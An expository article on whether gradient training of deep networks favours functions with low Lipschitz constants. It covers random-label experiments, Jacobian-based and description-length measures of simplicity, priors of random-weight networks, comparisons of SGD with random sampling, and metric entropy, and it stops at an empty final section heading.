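# Simplicity bias in deep networks: does gradient training favour functions with a low Lipschitz constant?

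## What the Lipschitz constant measures, and what it means for training to prefer simple functions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to pick simpler functions among those that fit the training data. Researchers use it to explain why deep neural networks work on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. Testing this idea requires a measure of simplicity. A common choice is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over the whole input domain. The constant is small only if the function changes slowly everywhere, because one steep region is enough to make it large.

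A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Gradient training sets the weights by repeatedly moving them against the gradient of a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the training labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on training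 data.

### The random-label puzzle

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) set off much of this research. It replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception-type image classifier with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. On test images, the network trained on true labels scored 85.75% and the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, which is chance level. The generalisation gap therefore grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90 while architecture, size and training method stayed the same. A larger network on ImageNet reached 95.20% training accuracy on a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

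Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of the set of functions a method can return, roughly how flexibly that set fits arbitrary labels. The bound is uninformative if the set can fit random labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why considering only the functions that training can reach does not help, since the same training procedure also produced the memorising networks. Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complex fits, does not explain the gap either. With two such techniques switched on, the Inception network scored 89.05%, only a few points better than without them.

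Many settings of the weights fit the true training labels perfectly but disagree about new images, and training ends at one of them. If that one tends to be simple, and if simple functions tend to be right about photographs, that would explain why trained networks classify new images well.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks there was never much of a puzzle. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It describes structured data reasonably well and can still fit pure noise exactly, because the penalty discourages high-degree terms without forbidding them. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. The example shows that a model able to fit noise can also generalise well. But the polynomial's penalty was added by hand, and the Inception network with its regularisers off has no such penalty,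 so the example doesn't show what preference, if any, that network's training has.

### The constant for a curve and for a layer

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. For a smooth function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. The line 3x + 2 has L = 3. The wave sin(5x) has slope 5cos(5x), so L = 5, although the wave never leaves the band between −1 and 1. The parabola x² has no finite constant on the whole line, since its slope 2x grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2.

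The domain matters as much for networks as for parabolas. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of x³ sin(x), which is practically the constant zero for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, although it looks far more complicated than x on a wider domain. A network may likewise be steep in regions of pixel space that contain no photographs.

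For a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, the offset b cancels in f(x) − f(y), so the ratio depends only on how much the matrix W stretches the difference x − y. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest stretching factor, which is called the spectral norm of W. For example, if W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, it stretches differences along the first coordinate the most, by a factor of 3, so L = 3.

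For a whole network, the equivalent of the slope is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Multiplying a small change in the input by this matrix gives approximately the change in the output. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the domain. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, each with its own matrix, so in principle one could check every piece and take the steepest, but in practice there are far too many. Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, and researchers work with substitutes.

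### Substitutes above and below the true constant

If one function stretches differences by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most a factor of L₂, their composition stretches them by at most a factor of L₁L₂. ReLU never stretches a difference, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

This spectral-norm product is easy to compute, but it can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 1/3, and the second multiplies them by 1/3 and 3. The product of spectral norms is 9, but the composite function returns every positive input unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In a deep image classifier, the overestimate can reach tens of orders of magnitude. The product is unavailable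 for standard transformers because their central component, dot-product self-attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*).

The largest norm of the input Jacobian over the training or test points gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because the maximum over a sample cannot exceed the maximum over the whole domain. The average norm over the same points is lower still. Both are called the "empirical Lipschitz constant" in the literature, so it is worth checking which one a study used.

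*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) introduced geometric complexity, which is closely related to the average. Geometric complexity is the mean, over the training data, of the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the input. For the layer that triples one coordinate and keeps the other, it is 3² + 1² = 10 whatever the data. Dherin and colleagues show that it is at most the square of the Lipschitz constant times the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller; here that bound is 3² × 2 = 18. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees low geometric complexity, but a network can have low geometric complexity and still be very steep where there are no training points.

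The average Jacobian norm is not quite equivalent to geometric complexity, though Khromov and Singh treat it as such. Geometric complexity averages the squared norm, which gives steep points extra weight. For example, two points with norms 1 and 3 have the same average norm as two points with norm 2, but their mean square is 5 rather than 4.

A network's sensitivity at a given input also depends on the direction in which the input is nudged. The spectral norm of the Jacobian measures sensitivity in the worst direction, while the Frobenius norm covers all directions. Novak and colleagues show that if independent Gaussian noise of variance ε is added to every input coordinate, the expected squared change of the output is approximately ε times the squared Frobenius norm. An image has thousands of directions, and a network can be insensitive to changes in nearly all of them and very sensitive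 in one.

| Measure | Over inputs | Over directions | Relation to the Lipschitz constant L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | worst case, whole domain | worst case | L itself |
| Spectral-norm product | worst case, whole domain | worst case, layer by layer | at or above L |
| Largest Jacobian norm on data | worst case among the data points | worst case (spectral norm) | at or below L |
| Average Jacobian norm on data | average | worst case (spectral) or all directions (Frobenius) | at or below L in the spectral version |
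| Geometric complexity | average over training points | all directions | at most L² times the smaller of input and output dimension |

### Multiplying every score by ten

All of these measures share a defect when the network is a classifier, because they can change even when its predictions do not. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every class score ten times larger but keeps the classes in the same order, so every prediction stays the same. The Lipschitz constant, however, becomes ten times larger, and geometric complexity a hundred times larger. Peleg and Hein (2024) add in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that training with cross-entropy, the usual loss, encourages this scaling, because once a network classifies all its training data correctly, scaling up the weights drives the loss towards zero.

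A raw constant that rises during training may reflect only growing confidence. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that the spectral-norm product kept rising after the generalisation gap had levelled off. The rise disappeared when they divided the product by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score. Margins need normalising just as much. Their distributions looked similar for networks trained on true and on random labels, and only normalisation made it clear that the random labels were the harder problem.

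The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, as Peleg and Hein show for two classes. Let g(x) be the lead of one class over the other, let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, and let z be any point on the decision boundary, where g(z) = 0. Then |g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖, so x lies at least |g(x)|/L away from the boundary. With a lead of 2 and a constant of 4, no change of the input shorter than 0.5 can flip the prediction. After the tenfold scaling, the ratio is 20/40 and the guarantee is the same. In their experiments, Peleg and Hein replaced L with the largest Jacobian norm on training and test data. The resulting ratio is still independent of scale, but it no longer guarantees a minimum distance because the estimate of L may be too low.

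Another repair is to measure how fast the softmax probabilities change, instead of the raw scores. Novak and colleagues did this and found the Jacobian of the raw scores less predictive of test performance. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half, by Luo's calculation, so the probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores. Using probabilities does not remove the dependence on scale, however. In the two-class example, with a lead of 2 that changes at slope 4, the winning class's probability changes at slope 0.42. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces that slope to less than one ten-millionth, because the probability is now very close to 1. On the decision boundary, the same scaling raises the slope from 1 to 10. Scaling up the scores can therefore lower the average slope over confidently classified points while raising the maximum slope.

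### Description length

Simplicity can be measured by length of description as well as by slope. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method computes it, but any compressed encoding gives an upper bound, and Wilson uses the file size of a stored model. For functions of a few bits, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) writes the outputs for all inputs as a string of zeros and ones and computes the string's Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which is low when the string compresses well. The paper also reports that networks did well on some non-random functions with maximum LZ complexity, so the measure misses some kinds of structure.

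Functions with similar description lengths can have very different Lipschitz constants. For example, x and 1000x can be computed by short programs of almost equal length, but their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 1000.

One advantage of description length is that a theorem links it to error on new data. In Wilson's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error is at most the training error plus √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, given the architecture, and n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the expected error of a function that takes 10,000 bits to describe exceeds its training error by at most about 26 percentage points. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The inequality is therefore consistent with both outcomes of the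 random-label experiment.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this type are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. They know of no theorem that derives good generalisation from a single function's simplicity, in any sense, without such an assumption. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to the Lipschitz constant. Evidence that training finds functions with small constants would not by itself explain why those functions classify new photographs correctly.

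### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that training prefers functions with a low Lipschitz constant can mean at least three things, depending on what the trained network is compared with. Published definitions do not settle which is meant. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes simplicity bias as a tendency to favour simple functions over complex ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the tendency as present "even before training".

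A preference for simple functions could mean that training lowers the Lipschitz constant from its value at random initialisation. This is unlikely. Dherin and colleagues found that deep networks under standard initialisation start close to the zero function, with geometric complexity near zero. To fit two training points with different targets, the function must have an average slope between them of at least the difference in targets divided by the distance between the points. Khromov and Singh saw the constant rise during training. This rise is not evidence against simplicity bias, because the bias is a preference among functions that fit the data, and the initial function did not fit it.

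A second reading is that training finds a function with a low Lipschitz constant compared with other functions that fit the same data. For example, a straight line through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) has constant 1, a zigzag through them can have a constant of a million, and the claim is that training ends near the line. This is hard to test because the alternative functions are hard to obtain. Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks that fit their training data about equally well, nearly all with 100% training accuracy. But gradient methods had produced every one of them, so the comparison can show which trained networks are less sensitive, but not whether they are all insensitive compared with fits that training never reaches. Comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two groups fit different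 labels. Random labels put unlike targets on neighbouring images, so any function that fits them has to be steep.

The remaining interpretation is that the optimiser causes the low constant, and that the architecture alone would not have produced it. Testing this requires networks that fit the data without gradient training. A crude way to get them is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep the draws that classify every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 and concluded that such networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein traced the result to SGD's starting weights, which were so large that SGD nearly stopped once it had fitted the data. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from those weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random draws averaged 82.8%. From a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the random draws did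 not improve. Wider networks increased SGD's advantage, and extra depth hurt both methods alike.

Sixteen images is a very small training set, but direct tests cannot go much further because the computation needed for random drawing grows exponentially with the number of examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), which estimated the outcome of random sampling for binary networks with 30 to 600 training examples, reports a diminishing advantage for gradient descent. Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a network. They proved that gradient descent is necessary for generalisation when width is large compared with depth, and that random weights that fit the training data suffice when depth is large compared with width.

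Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for ReLU networks that supports the architecture as the source of simplicity bias. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples, has an error rate of roughly wdWD/n on new inputs. This is because the large network can reproduce the small one in so many ways that a uniform draw is unlikely to pick a bad fit. Simplicity here means the size of the smallest network that can explain the data, and the Lipschitz constant does not appear in the rate. Of these studies, Peleg and Hein's comes closest to testing the Lipschitz claim, because they also compared margins divided by the largest Jacobian norm on the data. By that measure too, properly initialised SGD found better solutions than random sampling did.

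## Networks with random weights: are simple functions favoured before any training?

If the architecture favours simple functions, the preference should show up in untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for it in a network small enough that random weights produce the same function repeatedly. The network has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Each input is 0 or 1, and a threshold turns the output into 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so listing the output for each in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string that describes the function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

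The researchers drew the weights at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. A function's share of the draws estimates its prior probability P(f), the probability that random weights produce it. Many functions appeared more than once, whereas almost certainly none would have if all functions were equally likely. This puts the probabilities of the repeated functions some thirty orders of magnitude or more above the uniform value of 2⁻¹²⁸. The frequent functions had low LZ complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula, gave the same pattern.

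The network can represent complex functions, so an inability to do so does not explain why it produced mostly simple ones. The researchers picked 1,000 of the 2¹²⁸ functions uniformly at random and trained the network on each, and it reproduced every one. They did not measure a Lipschitz constant, and this experiment does not show whether LZ complexity suits functions of continuous inputs, such as pixel values.

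### Why a frequent function has a short description

Valle-Pérez and his co-authors had expected this pattern because of a bound that applies to many kinds of random process:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the LZ complexity of the function's output string, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. For the seven-input network, the fitted values are a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so every ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of 2^3.8, or about 14.

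The bound is related to, but weaker than, the coding theorem of Solomonoff and Levin, a result about the outputs of random computer programs. A probable function has a short description. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give each one a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. The best code words have a length of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function with probability 1/1024 needs about ten. The code word, together with a description of the network and the coding procedure, is a program that produces f. If c is the length of that extra description, which is the same for every function, then the Kolmogorov complexity of f, K(f), is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). The constants a and b appear when LZ complexity replaces Kolmogorov complexity.

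The inequality is only an upper bound, so it limits the probability of complex functions without guaranteeing that simple ones are likely. For example, XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its first two inputs is 1, has a very short description, but its probability in a single-layer network is zero because such a network cannot compute it. Larger networks can also have simple functions whose probability is far below the bound. However, the paper cites an argument by Dingle, Camargo and Louis that a random draw will usually produce a function whose probability is close to the bound.

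*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) lists further limitations. The rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. In experiments, the LZ version also works on small systems, but theory does not yet fully explain why. The bound implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, but it does not show that networks have any such bias. A network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would satisfy the bound, since no 128-bit string needs a program much longer than 128 bits.

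### The all-zero function in a perceptron

Mingard and his co-authors proved that the bias exists for the simplest network, the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the sum is positive. Suppose a perceptron has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and no constant offset, and that each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive. When only one input is 1, the sum equals that input's weight, so the perceptron returns 0 for every combination of inputs exactly when all seven weights are negative. This happens with probability 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the all-zero function would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which is smaller by a factor of about 2.7 × 10³⁶. Part of this difference arises because a perceptron cannot compute many of those functions.

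Their theorem covers the other functions as well. For a perceptron with n inputs, let t be the number of input combinations for which it returns 1. Every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then draws their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1, for example, the signs (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give t = 3, 2, 1 and 0. In general, each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different t, and all the patterns are equally likely.

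With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128, which is divided among all the functions with that t. Only one function has t = 0, so it gets the full 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1 and get 1/896 each on average. Far more have t near 64, so each of those is much less likely. Random weights thus favour functions whose output is nearly constant, which the paper calls low-entropy functions. This differs from favouring simple functions, since the alternating string 0101… is very simple but has t = 64. In the experiments, simpler functions were often also more likely than others with the same t, but how much more depended on the distribution of the weights.

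Mingard and co-authors proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the preference for near-constant outputs. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so this preference is consistent with a bias towards low Lipschitz constants. But a constant function cannot fit training data with two different labels, and the theorem does not cover the functions that can fit such data.

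### Each complex function is rare, but there are very many of them

A bias towards simple functions can mean that each simple function is more likely than each complex one, or that a randomly drawn function is probably simple. The first does not imply the second, because the number of functions with a complexity (description length) of K bits grows as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K changes as 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.9, a particular 20-bit function is 2⁹⁰ times more likely than a particular 120-bit function, but a random draw is about a thousand times more likely to have a complexity of 120 bits than of 20.

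Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this total probability. They used seven-input networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function, and drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with an adjustable spread σ_w. At σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of LZ complexity. They conclude that the bias exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions, though "exactly" is a little strong for a nearly flat curve. The measured curve is better evidence than the slope of 0.38 from 2018, which describes a ceiling on LZ values. That slope does not imply an offset, which would need a slope of 1 if LZ complexity counted true bits.

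Varying σ_w changes the strength of the simplicity bias in tanh networks but barely affects it in ReLU networks. As σ_w grows, tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This makes the outputs very sensitive to the inputs and weakens the preference for simple functions. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but there were so few of them that random draws mostly produced complex functions.

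The difference also appeared in trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs with a variant of SGD, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors on simple target functions. They usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the networks with σ_w = 8 learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. Choosing uniformly among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

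This experiment does not quite isolate the prior, because σ_w also sets the weights from which SGD starts, and Peleg and Hein showed how much those can matter. Mingard and colleagues also calculated what the prior alone would predict. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, that is 53% for an error of 1% and 0.1% for an error of 10%. They multiplied the measured prior at each level of complexity by this factor, using the five most accurate functions at that level. The result reproduced the main features of the distribution of complexities that SGD found, for both values of σ_w. At this scale, the prior can explain most of the difference without any special preference in the optimiser.

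Results on images were similar but less direct, because the networks were too large for the researchers to repeat the full calculation. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or 5,000 from CIFAR-10 had higher test error when σ_w was larger or the network was deeper. Random weights with a larger σ_w also gave more complex functions, with complexity measured as the fraction of images that have a nearby point the network classifies differently.

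### Comparing SGD with random draws

The prior can also be compared, function by function, with the results of training. Keeping only the random draws that fit the training data gives samples from the Bayesian posterior, in which functions that fit keep their relative prior probabilities and all others have probability zero. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this posterior with the functions that SGD finds.

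Their main experiment used 10,000 MNIST images, labelled odd or even, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They treated two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. Even this coarse definition allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random weights and stopped each run as soon as a pass through the data ended with no training errors.

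Random draws of weights would essentially never fit 10,000 images, so the study used a Gaussian-process approximation instead. As the layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution whose correlations depend on the architecture. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only linear algebra. One can then draw outputs for the test images without drawing weights.

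The two methods agreed closely. They shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. Under either method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews, though some were weaker. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason such networks generalise and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

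The adjustments are not always small. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, test error on the same MNIST task rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512. Much of the agreement also disappeared when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The shared functions then made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, and SGD's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The researchers argue that SGD follows the prior when a few functions occupy vastly more of the weight space than all the others, because it is then likely to start near one of them. Noisy labels rule out the functions with the largest volumes, and the details of the optimiser matter more among those that remain.

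### How much the agreement proves

The 97.70% overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. A network with an error of 1.88% makes fewer than two mistakes per 100 images on average, so any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same images will produce many of the same functions. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The low error of the Gaussian process is harder to dismiss, because that method used no gradient training.

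Peleg and Hein object that the approximation assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* shows that width matters when a product of random matrices is used to reconstruct a matrix with a simple structure (low rank) from a limited number of measurements. As the factors become wider, the entries of the product behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers, so in the limit the measurements give no information about the unmeasured parts of the matrix. Random draws that fit the measurements then do no better on those parts than draws made without them. In an infinitely wide image classifier, by contrast, the outputs for similar images remain correlated, so the training labels still give information about new images. Good results on MNIST at infinite width therefore may not carry over to other tasks.

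Early stopping may also have made SGD look more like random sampling. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, networks trained for a single pass had margins similar to those of randomly drawn networks, once both were divided by the largest Jacobian norm on the data. Further training improved the SGD networks. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the training data, test accuracy rose in almost every case. This would be hard to explain if SGD merely picked typical members of the set of networks that fit. However, Mingard and colleagues continued some runs with another optimiser, Adagrad, for 64 passes after the network had fitted the data, and found a similar correlation with the Gaussian process.

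Part of the dispute is about how to normalise the networks' scores. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's scores by a product of its layers' Frobenius norms, compared networks with the same loss after this rescaling, and found that randomly drawn networks improved with width. Peleg and Hein divided by the largest Jacobian norm on the data instead, and found that randomly drawn networks got worse with width. The test accuracy of these networks, which needs no normalisation, stayed about the same as width increased. The product of norms is a poor basis for comparing networks of different widths, because the amount by which it exceeds the true Lipschitz constant can change with width.

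### Counting the networks that fit

Chiang and colleagues' explanation of generalisation is known as the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Drawing random weights until a network fits the data is infeasible for 600 images in ten classes. A random guess gets every label right with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and random networks do not improve on this enough to make the search practical.

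*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* avoids this problem with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The algorithm moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts moves to combinations with low estimated counts and often rejects moves to those with high ones. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the next visit less likely. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. They then show the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, which is the accuracy that sampling such networks at random would almost always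 produce.

The experiment used three small convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and 30, 300 or 600 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, each with ten classes. The longest run took 645 hours. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks with gradient methods adapted to binary weights, using either all the training data at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). The smallest of the three networks had these test accuracies:

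| Data | Training images | Random sampling | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The other two networks showed the same trend, with some exceptions. The paper uses this trend to reconcile the earlier results, suggesting that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, the setting Peleg and Hein studied, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

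That reading is plausible, but the results are not enough to establish it. Gradient training did better in every comparison, always by at least five points. The trend also depends on how the advantage is measured. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Extrapolating from 600 images to the 50,000 or more in a standard training set would be a guess in either case. In the table, GD did at least as well as SGD throughout, so the advantage here does not come from the randomness of small batches.

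Other attempts to measure the volumes have produced results more favourable to random sampling. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the Wang–Landau method to a small network that separates points on a spiral. Most of the volume with no training errors belonged to networks with very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that typical networks with low training loss often matched or beat carefully tuned SGD on larger datasets, although in one of their examples this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with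 AdamW, a widely used gradient method, dropped to about 75%.

Random sampling also provably tolerates some wrong labels, but the guarantee is weak. Madhow and Wang extended their theorem to training sets in which an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the labels. For sufficiently deep networks and enough data, the error of a random fit is at most about Wε, where W is the width, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network 100 neurons wide with 1% of the labels altered, this bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. Random fits can evidently do much better than the theorem guarantees. The Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues, which corresponds to infinite width, had an error of only 5.80% with 20% of its labels randomised.

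## Does a smoother function contain less information?

The experiments with random weights measured simplicity by how well a table of a function's outputs compresses, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures how fast the function can change. A small Lipschitz constant limits the information in a function, but a function with a short description can still have a large Lipschitz constant. Evidence that networks favour compressible functions therefore doesn't show, by itself, that they favour functions with a low Lipschitz constant.

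An exact description of a curve can take infinitely many bits, so any comparison has to fix an accuracy ε. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, studied what statisticians now usually call metric entropy. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) explains that this is the smallest number of bits that suffices to describe any member of a set to within ε. For functions, "within ε" means here that the description is off by at most ε at every input. According to Xiong (2023), in *A Note on Metric Entropy*, it takes on the order of (L/ε)^d bits to describe a function whose inputs are d numbers between 0 and 1 and whose Lipschitz constant is at most L.

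### Counting zigzag paths

In one dimension, the result follows from a short argument. Let f be a function on [0, 1] with f(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If we divide the interval into steps of length ε/L, f changes by at most ε in each step. A zigzag path g that also starts at 0 and rises or falls by exactly ε in each step can stay within ε of f.

To see why, suppose f and g are at most ε apart when a step begins. f changes by at most ε during the step, so it ends at most 2ε from g's starting height. If f ends above that height, g rises by ε over the step, and otherwise it falls by ε, so the two are again at most ε apart at the end. They also stay within ε of each other during the step, because g has the steepest slope that f is allowed, so the gap f − g changes in only one direction. Recording each choice of up or down takes one bit, which makes L/ε bits in total.

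No code can do much better for every such function. Consider all the zigzags with slope L or −L whose steps are slightly longer than ε/L. At the first step where two zigzags differ, one rises and the other falls, so they end that step more than 2ε apart. A single description cannot be within ε of both, so every zigzag needs its own description and the code needs at least one bit per full step.

At ε = 0.1, 10 bits are therefore enough to describe any function with L = 1, and no code can describe all of them with fewer than 9. With L = 10, the figures are 100 and 99. If f(0) can be anywhere between −1 and 1, four more bits are enough to record it. f(0) must be bounded, because otherwise the constant functions alone would need unlimited bits.

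In d dimensions, cubes with sides of length ε/L replace the steps, and (L/ε)^d of them fit into the unit cube. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁰ bits for L = 1, or about 1.25 gigabytes, and 10²⁰ bits for L = 10. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out a factor that depends on d. But increasing the Lipschitz constant tenfold multiplies the number of bits by ten in one dimension and by ten billion in ten dimensions.

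A small Lipschitz constant therefore puts only a very loose limit on information when a function has many inputs. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits. Networks of this size can approximate only a tiny fraction of the ten-input functions with L = 10 to within 0.1, so any function they compute is already simple compared with a typical function of that steepness. The gap is even larger for image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

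Other restrictions can reduce the information much further. UC San Diego's *MATH 281C*, lecture notes on mathematical statistics, gives Kolmogorov's result that the exponent falls from d to d/2 if the first derivatives are also Lipschitz, meaning that the function's slope changes slowly. Each further derivative with a similar bound lowers the exponent again. Convex Lipschitz functions, which curve upwards everywhere, also have the exponent d/2. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, halving the exponent lowers the number of bits from the order of 10¹⁰ to the order of 10⁵.

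### A fast sine wave and a gentle random curve

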